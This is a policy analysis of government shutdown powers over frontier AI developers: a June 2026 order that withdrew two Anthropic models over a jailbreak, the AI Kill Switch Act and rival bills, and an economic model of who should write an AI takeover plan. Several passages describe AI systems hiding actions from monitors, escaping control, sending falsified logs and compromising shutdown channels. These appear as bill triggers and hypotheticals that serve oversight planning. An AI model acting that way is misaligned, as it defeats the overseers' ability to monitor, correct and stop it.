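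An up-to-date inventory of the weights, a list of customers who cannot do without the service, and agreements that keep key engineers at work would help a bankruptcy trustee as much as an official sent to contain a dangerous model. A developer may already have all of this in its files, but none of the three sets of rules requires the developer to compile it for anyone else.

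## Government orders to AI developers: the June 2026 case and the shutdown bills

None of the rules on AI developers' safety documents requires a plan for obeying a government order. In June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order restricted what Anthropic could offer, and the company's own staff carried it out. Officials did not try to run the company or wind it down.

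### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic added software that blocks risky requests and sends them to a weaker model.

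Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and the two had tested the safeguards together for weeks. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source who said only that the government had not objected.

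The models came out on Tuesday, June 9. That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning.

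Accounts of that Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had talked to Anthropic for hours early in the day, trying to get it to pull the model. A source at the company said it was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m., to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Either way, Anthropic did not withdraw the models voluntarily.

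Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then used export controls. His letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., required the company to get a license before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

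Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. American customers lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Allied governments also lost access, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many of them already relied on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Anthropic's other models stayed online, which probably prevented much worse disruption.

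### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled, with the controls still in place. When the talks resumed, the company tried to show that it had already solved the problem. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged its changes inadequate and asked for more, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

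On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

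Anthropic made a small technical fix and broader promises about its conduct. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In a statement quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity.

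Anthropic never accepted that the jailbreak was serious. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. The company was defending its product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. This is good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little extra help, but weaker evidence about the next one. Officials may reasonably have worried that the filter had other weaknesses.

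The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to settle this. The letter did not specify the government's concern, so Anthropic had to learn in meetings what would satisfy the government. Those meetings included people from the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical issue.

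### A letter ready to send, but no plan

Officials were partly prepared, as the FDIC was when Silicon Valley Bank failed, because they had a legal instrument that worked within hours. Under export law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

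Some officials had also considered using export controls against these models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organizations access to Mythos.

There is little sign of preparation beyond that. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He also denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. That may be true, but most of the reported technical work with other agencies came after the order. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that the government had apparently been caught by surprise and had to scramble.

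The president had signed two documents on AI earlier that month that might have contained a plan. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, and mainly concerned unreleased models. In a national security memorandum three days later, he told agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. That memorandum dealt with a company cutting off the government, but in the emergency a week later the government had to cut off a company's customers.

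Because Lutnick used a law written for another purpose, the order had some odd effects. His letter cited the danger that the models would be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. It also distinguished people by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak works. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that controls on a model's weights could keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model when the company needs them to repair it. A plan drafted before the emergency would probably have included an exception for them.

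The legal basis was also uncertain. When a customer uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the customer receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory plausible, at least for the weights, but notes that the House thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

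One company sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. If a judge had suspended the order while a model was causing harm, officials would have had to find another legal power immediately.

Anthropic's side of the operation went better. The company withdrew a product from the public worldwide less than five hours after receiving the letter, which suggests that a large developer can quickly stop serving a model from computers it controls or rents. The order did not test whether a developer could shut down a model its own work depends on, or a stolen copy, since it restricted only foreigners' access and apparently let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models.

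### Companies begin writing the next procedure

After the controls ended, Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft rules for judging the severity of jailbreaks. Their first proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the worst cases, Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

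A shared scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic could not agree on how bad the problem was. But a company that helps write the scale can tilt it in its own favor. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things, which was Anthropic's main argument against the order. The criterion is sensible, but it would be better for the government to write its own threshold for intervening, or at least to test the companies' scale on past cases before relying on it.

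In its June 12 statement, Anthropic asked for more than a voluntary arrangement, supporting a government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler seemed content with his bureau's existing powers. He told the committee he expected more rules on frontier releases, but that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the June executive order.

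### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government a purpose-built power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites as reasons the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the Fable 5 order, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

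The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. It would cover a company that operates a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt.

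A company that kept all its models to itself would therefore be exempt, however dangerous the models were. The text is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one for its own research, but the duties probably extend to both. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which is useful because cloud prices change. But the cost test would depend on facts about training that developers know and outsiders have often misjudged.

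Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Each company would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The Secretary must also consider, but need not require, gentler options such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages, for example, could cope more easily with a slower model than with none.

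### When the government could act

The Secretary could give an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
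- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, getting around its monitoring, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

Events during structured testing do not count. The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and a company would test less if every failure could lead to a shutdown.

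The bill gives officials no power to act until an incident occurs, so it would probably not have covered the Fable 5 case, one of the two events its sponsors cite. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model. Officials feared what other people might do with the model, but nobody had died and no one had lost control of it.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because it began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of test it excludes, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken out is arguably no longer in one. A company resisting an order could still argue that the incident arose from structured testing. The sponsors could add a sentence to the bill to settle this question, which officials should not have to do during an attack.

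The trigger is broad for a model that misbehaves on its own, because loss of control requires no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that quietly disabled a log during ordinary work might qualify. The requirement that any order be proportionate would have to prevent overreaction.

The bill's emergency power requires an incident, but some supporters describe it as broader. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does mention a credible risk, but in the passage on the graduated measures a company might have to build.

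### The order, the audit and the appeal

An order could require any of the four technical actions. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, tell users and operators how it affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance by audit, on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress.

The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators need these to find out what went wrong, and a company with something to hide might prefer to delete them. But the bill does not specify who should hold the weights, where, or how they should be protected. After a shutdown, a dangerous model would normally stay on the computers of the company that had lost control of it.

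If the Secretary orders a shutdown at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the company has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Anthropic had no timetable like this in June.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a chance for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for coverage, would owe that entire amount after 25 days. These fines would be a much stronger incentive to comply than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

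The table compares the two procedures.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| Ground for the order | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | An incident that has already occurred |
| Company's duty | License before giving foreigners access | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown |
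| Weights and records | No reported duty to preserve them | Company must preserve both |
| How the order ends | Lutnick withdrew it after the talks | No procedure apart from the appeal |

The last row would have mattered most to Anthropic, which switched its models off within hours but waited nearly three weeks for permission to switch them back on. The bill has detailed steps for imposing an order but no test that a repaired model has to pass.

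### A capability without a plan

The bill would require companies to be able to shut a system down, but not to write a shutdown plan or practice it. The government would not have to write a plan either. The Secretary would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but companies would not have to follow them. The standards might come three months after the binding rule they are supposed to help companies meet.

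A shutdown capability, like a plan, can be unreliable if no one has tested it. A company might discover during an emergency that its shutdown command does not reach copies of the model at one of its cloud suppliers. Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That grace period is reasonable for a defect found in a drill, but a company that runs no drills may first discover the defect when the government orders a shutdown, and could then claim the same protection.

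The Secretary could probably close some of these gaps by regulation. A rule that companies must "maintain" a capability could reasonably require them to prove every year that they have it. The bill also lets the Secretary demand documents and testimony, and it protects companies' confidential filings from public records requests. Depending on how energetic it is, the agency might use these powers to collect lists of data centers, essential customers and key engineers and write its own plan, or it might just publish the voluntary standards and wait.

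Regulation could not give the Secretary the power to run a company. The Secretary could order a developer to stop a model but could not replace its managers, take custody of the weights, keep its engineers at work or pay for a vital service to continue. If the managers refused the order, the government could fine them and go to court. Those powers may be enough for an ordinary malfunction, when the managers have every reason to want the model off. They would not be enough if the managers thought the government was wrong, as Anthropic's did in June, and decided not to comply.

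### The other bills and who would write the procedure

The main alternatives in Congress would give the emergency power to the Commerce Department instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would set up federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent. That trigger suits a case like Fable 5 better because officials could act before the harm occurred, although they would still have to show that the risk was catastrophic. Fines for violating the Act would reach $1 million per violation per day.

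Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's version would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

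These differences affect who could write a good emergency procedure. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would be the natural author, since a regulator that can refuse a release can first ask to see a tested shutdown procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar leverage over reactor operators. The government would be a stronger candidate under the SAFE AI Act. Evaluators who work inside a company every day would learn which systems depend on which models, reducing the company's information advantage. But they might also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so an agency would have to begin planning without them.

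If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and one of the Commerce bills, two departments could order the same developer to shut down the same model on different grounds. The FDIC's two resolution divisions hindered each other in 2023 even though they belonged to one agency. An October 2026 paper from Brown University similarly concluded that proposals for intervening in AI development specify who decides but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

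Chinese emergency policy divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and the authorities have begun to extend this framework to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that safety frameworks like those of Western developers could cover prevention and warning. Companies would then write much of the plan for the period before an emergency, when they know the most and still control their systems.

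The American bills are strongest on response. A recovery plan would need a separate author, and the government is the better candidate because a company will nearly always think its model is ready to return to service before officials do. In the June 2026 case, Anthropic thought its model was ready from the first evening.

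## How to choose the author of an AI takeover plan

A developer knows more about its systems than any official, but it has more reason to want a gentle takeover plan. Economists have a standard model for weighing a well-informed author's bias against a neutral author's lack of information, and it gives a rough rule for when the developer should write the plan.

### Bias against ignorance

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed how much a decision maker can learn from a better-informed adviser with different aims. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) asked when the decision maker should let the adviser decide instead.

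To apply this to a takeover plan, we can treat each possible plan as a point on a line from 0 to 1. At 0 the government shuts the developer down completely, and at 1 it imposes only the lightest restriction. The right plan for the public depends on facts about the developer's systems and is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line. The developer knows where that point is but prefers a lighter intervention, higher on the line by a distance b. The authority wants the right plan but does not know where it is.

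The loss from a plan is the square of its distance from the right one, so an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1. A developer that writes the plan always misses by b, for a loss of b². To keep the arithmetic simple, the developer's plan may fall slightly past the end of the line. An authority that knows nothing about where the right plan lies does best to choose the midpoint. Its error then ranges from 0 to 0.5, and its average loss is the integral of (x − 0.5)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

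The developer should therefore write the plan only if b² is less than 1/12, that is, if b is below about 0.29. If b is 0.1, the loss from the developer's plan is 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from the uninformed authority's plan.

Inspection strengthens the case for having the authority write the plan. If inspectors learn which half of the line contains the right plan, the authority chooses the middle of that half, and its average loss falls to a quarter. In general, if the authority can narrow the right plan to a stretch of width w, its average loss is w²/12, and the developer should write the plan only if b is below about 0.29w.

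| What the authority knows | Cost of its plan | Developer should write if b is below | Better author if b = 0.1 (developer's cost 0.010) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.29 | Developer |
| Which half | 0.021 | 0.14 | Developer |
| Which quarter | 0.005 | 0.07 | Authority |

At b = 0.1, the authority becomes the better author once it can narrow the right plan to about a third of the line, even if it knows less than the developer.

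### Asking the developer

The authority could also write the plan itself and ask the developer for the facts. If the authority believed whatever it was told, the developer would overstate the right point by 0.1. The authority would expect this and adjust, so the developer would exaggerate further, and precise answers would become useless. Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser in the developer's position can still credibly report which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in.

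At b = 0.1 there are two ranges, which meet at 0.3. If the developer reports "low", the authority chooses 0.15, and if it reports "high", the authority chooses 0.65. A developer that knows the right point is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The average loss is 0.031, which is much lower than from guessing but three times as high as from letting the developer write the plan. It is also higher than from an inspection that finds the right half. Once b reaches 0.25, the developer's reports contain no usable information.

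In this version of the model, letting the developer write the plan is better than having the government write it from the developer's unverified answers whenever b is below 0.29. A government that relies on company questionnaires would do the work of writing the plan without gaining the independence that justifies it.

Questioning the developer can help even after an inspection, but not always. If both sides know that inspectors have found the correct half, the developer's answers reduce the loss further, from 0.021 to 0.015. If inspectors have found the correct quarter, questions add nothing, because a bias of 0.1 is too large relative to the remaining uncertainty. If the developer does not know what the inspectors found, it may become less forthcoming. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a decision maker's private information can make an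 expert's answers less informative.

A developer's records are more useful to officials than its answers to their questions. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of unverified talk from models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Asking for a cloud contract or an access log is closer to the second case. If officials know that a contract must exist and the developer will not produce it, they can assume that it contains something awkward. This gives the developer a reason to hand it over.

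In Dessein's analysis, however, a decision maker who keeps the right to approve or veto a proposal usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that the informed party starts proposing whatever will avoid a veto. But a veto in the model only lets the decision maker choose between the proposal and a fixed alternative. Bank regulators can also send a plan back for correction, and the early living wills improved when regulators did this.

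Another option is to use an intermediary, and Dessein found cases in which the decision maker should give control to one. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that a minister can sometimes do better by hearing from a biased junior official through a senior official with the opposite bias than by delegating. A safety agency that is slightly too inclined to favor shutdowns might therefore be a good filter for a developer that is too reluctant to accept them, though this would depend on knowing roughly how biased each one is.

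### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure b for a real company, so the thresholds can help identify which factors matter but can't be used to calculate an answer. The economic model also assumes away several problems that have ruined real plans.

A developer may be wrong about itself, as BP was when it misjudged how much oil its own contractors could recover. If a developer's honest mistakes about its systems typically amount to 0.2 on the line, and are unrelated to where the right plan lies, they add 0.04 to the average squared error of its plan. At b = 0.1 the total is 0.05, and an authority that knows only which half of the line contains the right plan becomes the better author. Honest mistakes are quite likely when AI agents do much of the work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends its operator falsified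 logs for weeks, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The economic model also assumes that whoever writes a plan carries it out. In practice the author may have no power over the people who must act, as Shoreham's owner had none over the county police. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that states need to settle well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They rated 13 capabilities a government might need in an AI emergency, such as containing a deployed model. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. These ratings are tentative, since they are the researchers' own judgments and cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list.

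Plans also go out of date. If the right plan has typically moved by 0.15 since the last inspection, an authority that once knew which quarter of the range it was in now has an average loss of about 0.028, and a developer with a bias of 0.1 is again the better author. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times in one year, and governments are often slow to update their plans. Egan, Michaels and Withers point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision.

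Finally, a good plan is a security risk because it would help a thief as much as an official, and the thief could be an AI system. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could compromise the computers that would carry a shutdown order. A developer whose AI agents can read most of its internal files should probably keep the plan where they can't read it, and no single document should contain everything. These precautions protect the secrets but make the plan harder to use in an emergency.

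### The case for the developer

Much of a takeover plan is technical description, which only the developer can write accurately and correct on the day something changes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including informing the public about a model's risks and providing models for the government to test. Egan and colleagues expect leading AI companies and their computing suppliers to be among the first to notice an incident.

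Governments also have trouble hiring people who could do this work. The top salary in the 2025 federal budget request for AI evaluation, which covered the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was $164,000 a year. In November 2025, OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

A company asked to plan for its own takeover may plan for its own survival instead. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that the companies rehearsing for a public backlash expect it to follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. They are preparing mainly by trying to educate members of Congress, and they hope to shape the laws that would follow. This is different from planning to hand over access to their systems, though OpenAI told Curi that its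 teams work through a range of scenarios, some of which may be more practical.

Companies' proposals for regulation leave them similar discretion. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) would require outside audits and government testing before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) notes that the developer would write both its safety framework and the report on it and decide what to redact, and that the auditor would not judge whether the report was complete.

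Supporters of developer authorship can reply that these faults come from weak review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that somebody outside the company settle disputes about redactions. These measures would deal well with missing facts, because a reviewer can notice that a list of data centers is too short. They would help less with the decision about when officials should step in, because a developer could satisfy every formal standard with a trigger that will almost never go off.

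Experience with safety frameworks also does not settle who should write the plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the purpose of such frameworks to that of fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A takeover plan is like a fire escape, and a developer has less reason to write a good plan if using it means losing control of the company.

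### The case for the authority

The government would give the order, and only the government can use most of the powers behind it. It can also plan for things that no company will write down, such as how to replace the chief executive or what to do if the company refuses to comply. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its blueprint, as Khan reproduces it. It says that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development.

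Officials are also better placed to keep the legal part current. Egan and colleagues recommend that a group of agencies write playbooks that list the government's powers for each kind of AI risk and explain how to alert senior decision makers, with classified sections where necessary. Somebody has to maintain such a list because powers can expire. One power they discuss is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Key parts of it expired in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by the beginning of November. A company's lawyers might notice this, but they would have no reason to find the government an alternative.

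However, a plan written by the authority may be legally sound but technically useless. Mengesha and colleagues found that governments seemed least ready to use the capabilities that involve private AI infrastructure, which are the ones a takeover would need most. Officials could ask the company for help, but they would then again be relying on its unverified answers.

The best reply to the objection that an authority knows less than the company is that it can inspect the company. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Finding inspectors is harder than funding them. Egan and colleagues discuss a budget of $59.2 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about 0.05 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. Inspectors would also have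 to return often, because an old inspection can be less useful than a biased company's current knowledge.

This reply is convincing for the plan's large choices, but much less so for the exact sequence of commands that moves a service from one model to another, which may change every week.

### The case for dividing the work

A company's bias varies across the parts of the plan. The company has little to gain from giving the wrong address for a data center, which inspectors can easily catch, but a great deal to gain from setting a high threshold for intervention. If b is small for the inventory and large for the triggers, the delegation model implies that the two should have different authors.

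*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a "disaster resilience plan" for dangerous models that a company uses internally. Governments, companies, outside experts and public AI safety institutes would write the plan together, and a government agency would hold it. It would set out the available powers and the points at which officials could contain an incident. Operators of American nuclear plants and the surrounding governments already divide emergency planning between them.

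*Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) suggests that sharing control can make the informed party more candid. A decision maker can gain by giving the better-informed party control of one of two activities if they are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when the other goes well. But sharing control makes communication worse and is never the best choice when the activities are substitutes.

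A government that divides the work should avoid giving two parties two versions of the same job. For example, a developer's own off switch and the government's power to disconnect the developer's data centers look more like substitutes than complements. If different parties control them, each may neglect its own because the other exists. A list of hospitals that need a model and a decision about whether to suspend it are complements, because each is more useful with the other.

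The most serious objection to splitting the plan is that the developer would still steer it through the technical annex, because an official can choose only from the options the developer lists there. If the annex contains "slow the model down" and "shut everything down" but nothing in between, the official will probably slow the model down. The two halves may also be inconsistent, and each author can then blame the other.

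One agency therefore has to be responsible for the whole plan, including the parts it did not write. It can demand additional options, compare the company's lists with what customers and suppliers report, and run exercises to test whether the two halves work together. The developer would still have influence, but only over technical matters, where inspectors can check it, so the divided plan seems better than either of the others.

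### Who would write each part

The table shows how seven parts of a takeover plan would be assigned under each arrangement.

| Part of the plan | Developer as author | Authority as author | Divided plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of weights, computers and people with access | Developer | Authority, from inspections and records | Developer, with spot checks by the authority |
| Dependencies: who relies on the model, and what it relies on | Developer, from its contracts | Authority, from surveys of customers and suppliers | Both, each from its own sources |
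| Technical steps | Developer | Authority's engineers | Developer, with tests by the authority |
| Triggers for intervention | Developer, subject to review | Authority | Authority, using the developer's test results |
| Choice of action | Developer's preferred sequence | Authority | Authority |
| Chain of command | Developer, for its own staff | Authority | Authority, with engineers whom the developer names |
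| Exercises | Developer runs them and reports the results | Authority designs and grades them | Authority designs and grades them, and both take part |

The list of who depends on a developer's models needs two sources because the developer may not know who its users are. It might sell access to a software company that sells a product to a hospital. The developer would know only that it has one large customer, and the hospital may not know which model it is using. A health ministry could ask the hospitals and the software company what they rely on, and compare their replies with the developer's list.

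Shared authorship is probably least wise for triggers, though it is most tempting there. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement about whether somebody has crossed a threshold can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. If the developer and the authority must agree that an emergency exists, the developer can delay action by disagreeing. The trigger should take the developer's test results into account without giving the developer a vote.

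The one exception is the technical settings of automatic circuit breakers, which work like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. The developer would have to build these breakers into its own systems, so it should write their settings, within limits that the authority sets. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow. It separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. Those cases require measures that officials escalate step by step, and a company cannot authorize most of them.

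The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A plan with separate entries for suspending one service, taking custody of the model weights and replacing the managers would let officials choose the smallest intervention that works.

The chain of command has to extend beyond the developer. Colgan and colleagues describe six levels of response to an AI system that is out of control. At the first three, the developer can monitor the system, revoke its credentials and shut down the copies it runs. At the next three, the government needs help from the data center's operator, then the network companies, and finally the electric utility. They regard cutting the power as a weak last resort, partly because backup generators kept data centers running in two recent cases when their grid connection failed.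 If companies will not act voluntarily, the government's realistic option is a court order. A developer cannot give orders to these other companies, so a chain of command that it wrote alone would stop after the third level.

### A 72-hour suspension

In this invented example, four hundred hospitals use an AI model to sort urgent messages from patients and to warn of dangerous drug combinations. Three hundred of them reach it through the developer's servers. The other hundred use a product from a medical software company, which runs a licensed copy of the model in a rented data center. An older model could do most of this work but takes about two hours to start at full scale.

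On Friday afternoon, government testers find that the model has been hiding some of its actions from monitoring software. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make this grounds for an order. At 6 p.m., officials order the model suspended for 72 hours.

Suppose first that the developer wrote the plan. The plan calls for slowing the model down before suspending it, and the company warns that patients could die if officials insist on more. The warning may be true, but the officials have no other source of information about the hospitals. They let the company follow its plan until 10 p.m. The company uses the time to start the older model. Its engineers then switch to it in ten minutes, and almost nobody at the three hundred hospitals notices.

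The plan does not mention the other hundred hospitals, because the developer does not run the copy of the model they use. Officials learn about that copy on Saturday afternoon, when a hospital calls to ask whether the order applies to its software. They need another order for the software company, whose lawyers want to know the legal basis. By then the software company has been running the suspended model for most of a day. On Sunday the developer announces that it has fixed the fault, and under its plan its own safety team certifies the repair. On Monday evening, officials can accept the developer's word or extend the order without being able to explain what would satisfy them. The plan would have worked very well until Sunday if all the hospitals had used the developer's servers.

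If the authority wrote the plan, the health department has already surveyed the hospitals, so it knows about both groups and starts calling them at 5 p.m. on Friday to bring in extra staff. Government lawyers have already drafted an order for each company. At 6 p.m. the developer receives its order, with a technical procedure attached for disabling the accounts that the hospital service uses.

That procedure was correct in the spring. Since then the developer has moved the older model onto the same accounts, so disabling them would cut off the replacement too. An engineer at the company points this out, but the official on duty cannot tell whether the problem is real or a delaying tactic, and insists on disabling the accounts. Both models go offline. A government specialist confirms the mistake at midnight, and the older model is running by 2 a.m. By then the hospitals have sorted messages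 by hand for eight hours, and several have sent ambulances elsewhere. The authority does better on Monday, because its plan includes a test that the repaired model must pass.

Under the divided plan, the developer updated the technical steps on Wednesday, so they include the change to the accounts. The inventory lists the software company's copy, which the developer had left out, because the health department's survey found it during an exercise last year. The agency knows from the same exercise that most hospitals can manage with the older model. As Gruetzemacher argues, officials are more likely to authorize a drastic measure if they expect its side effects to be manageable.

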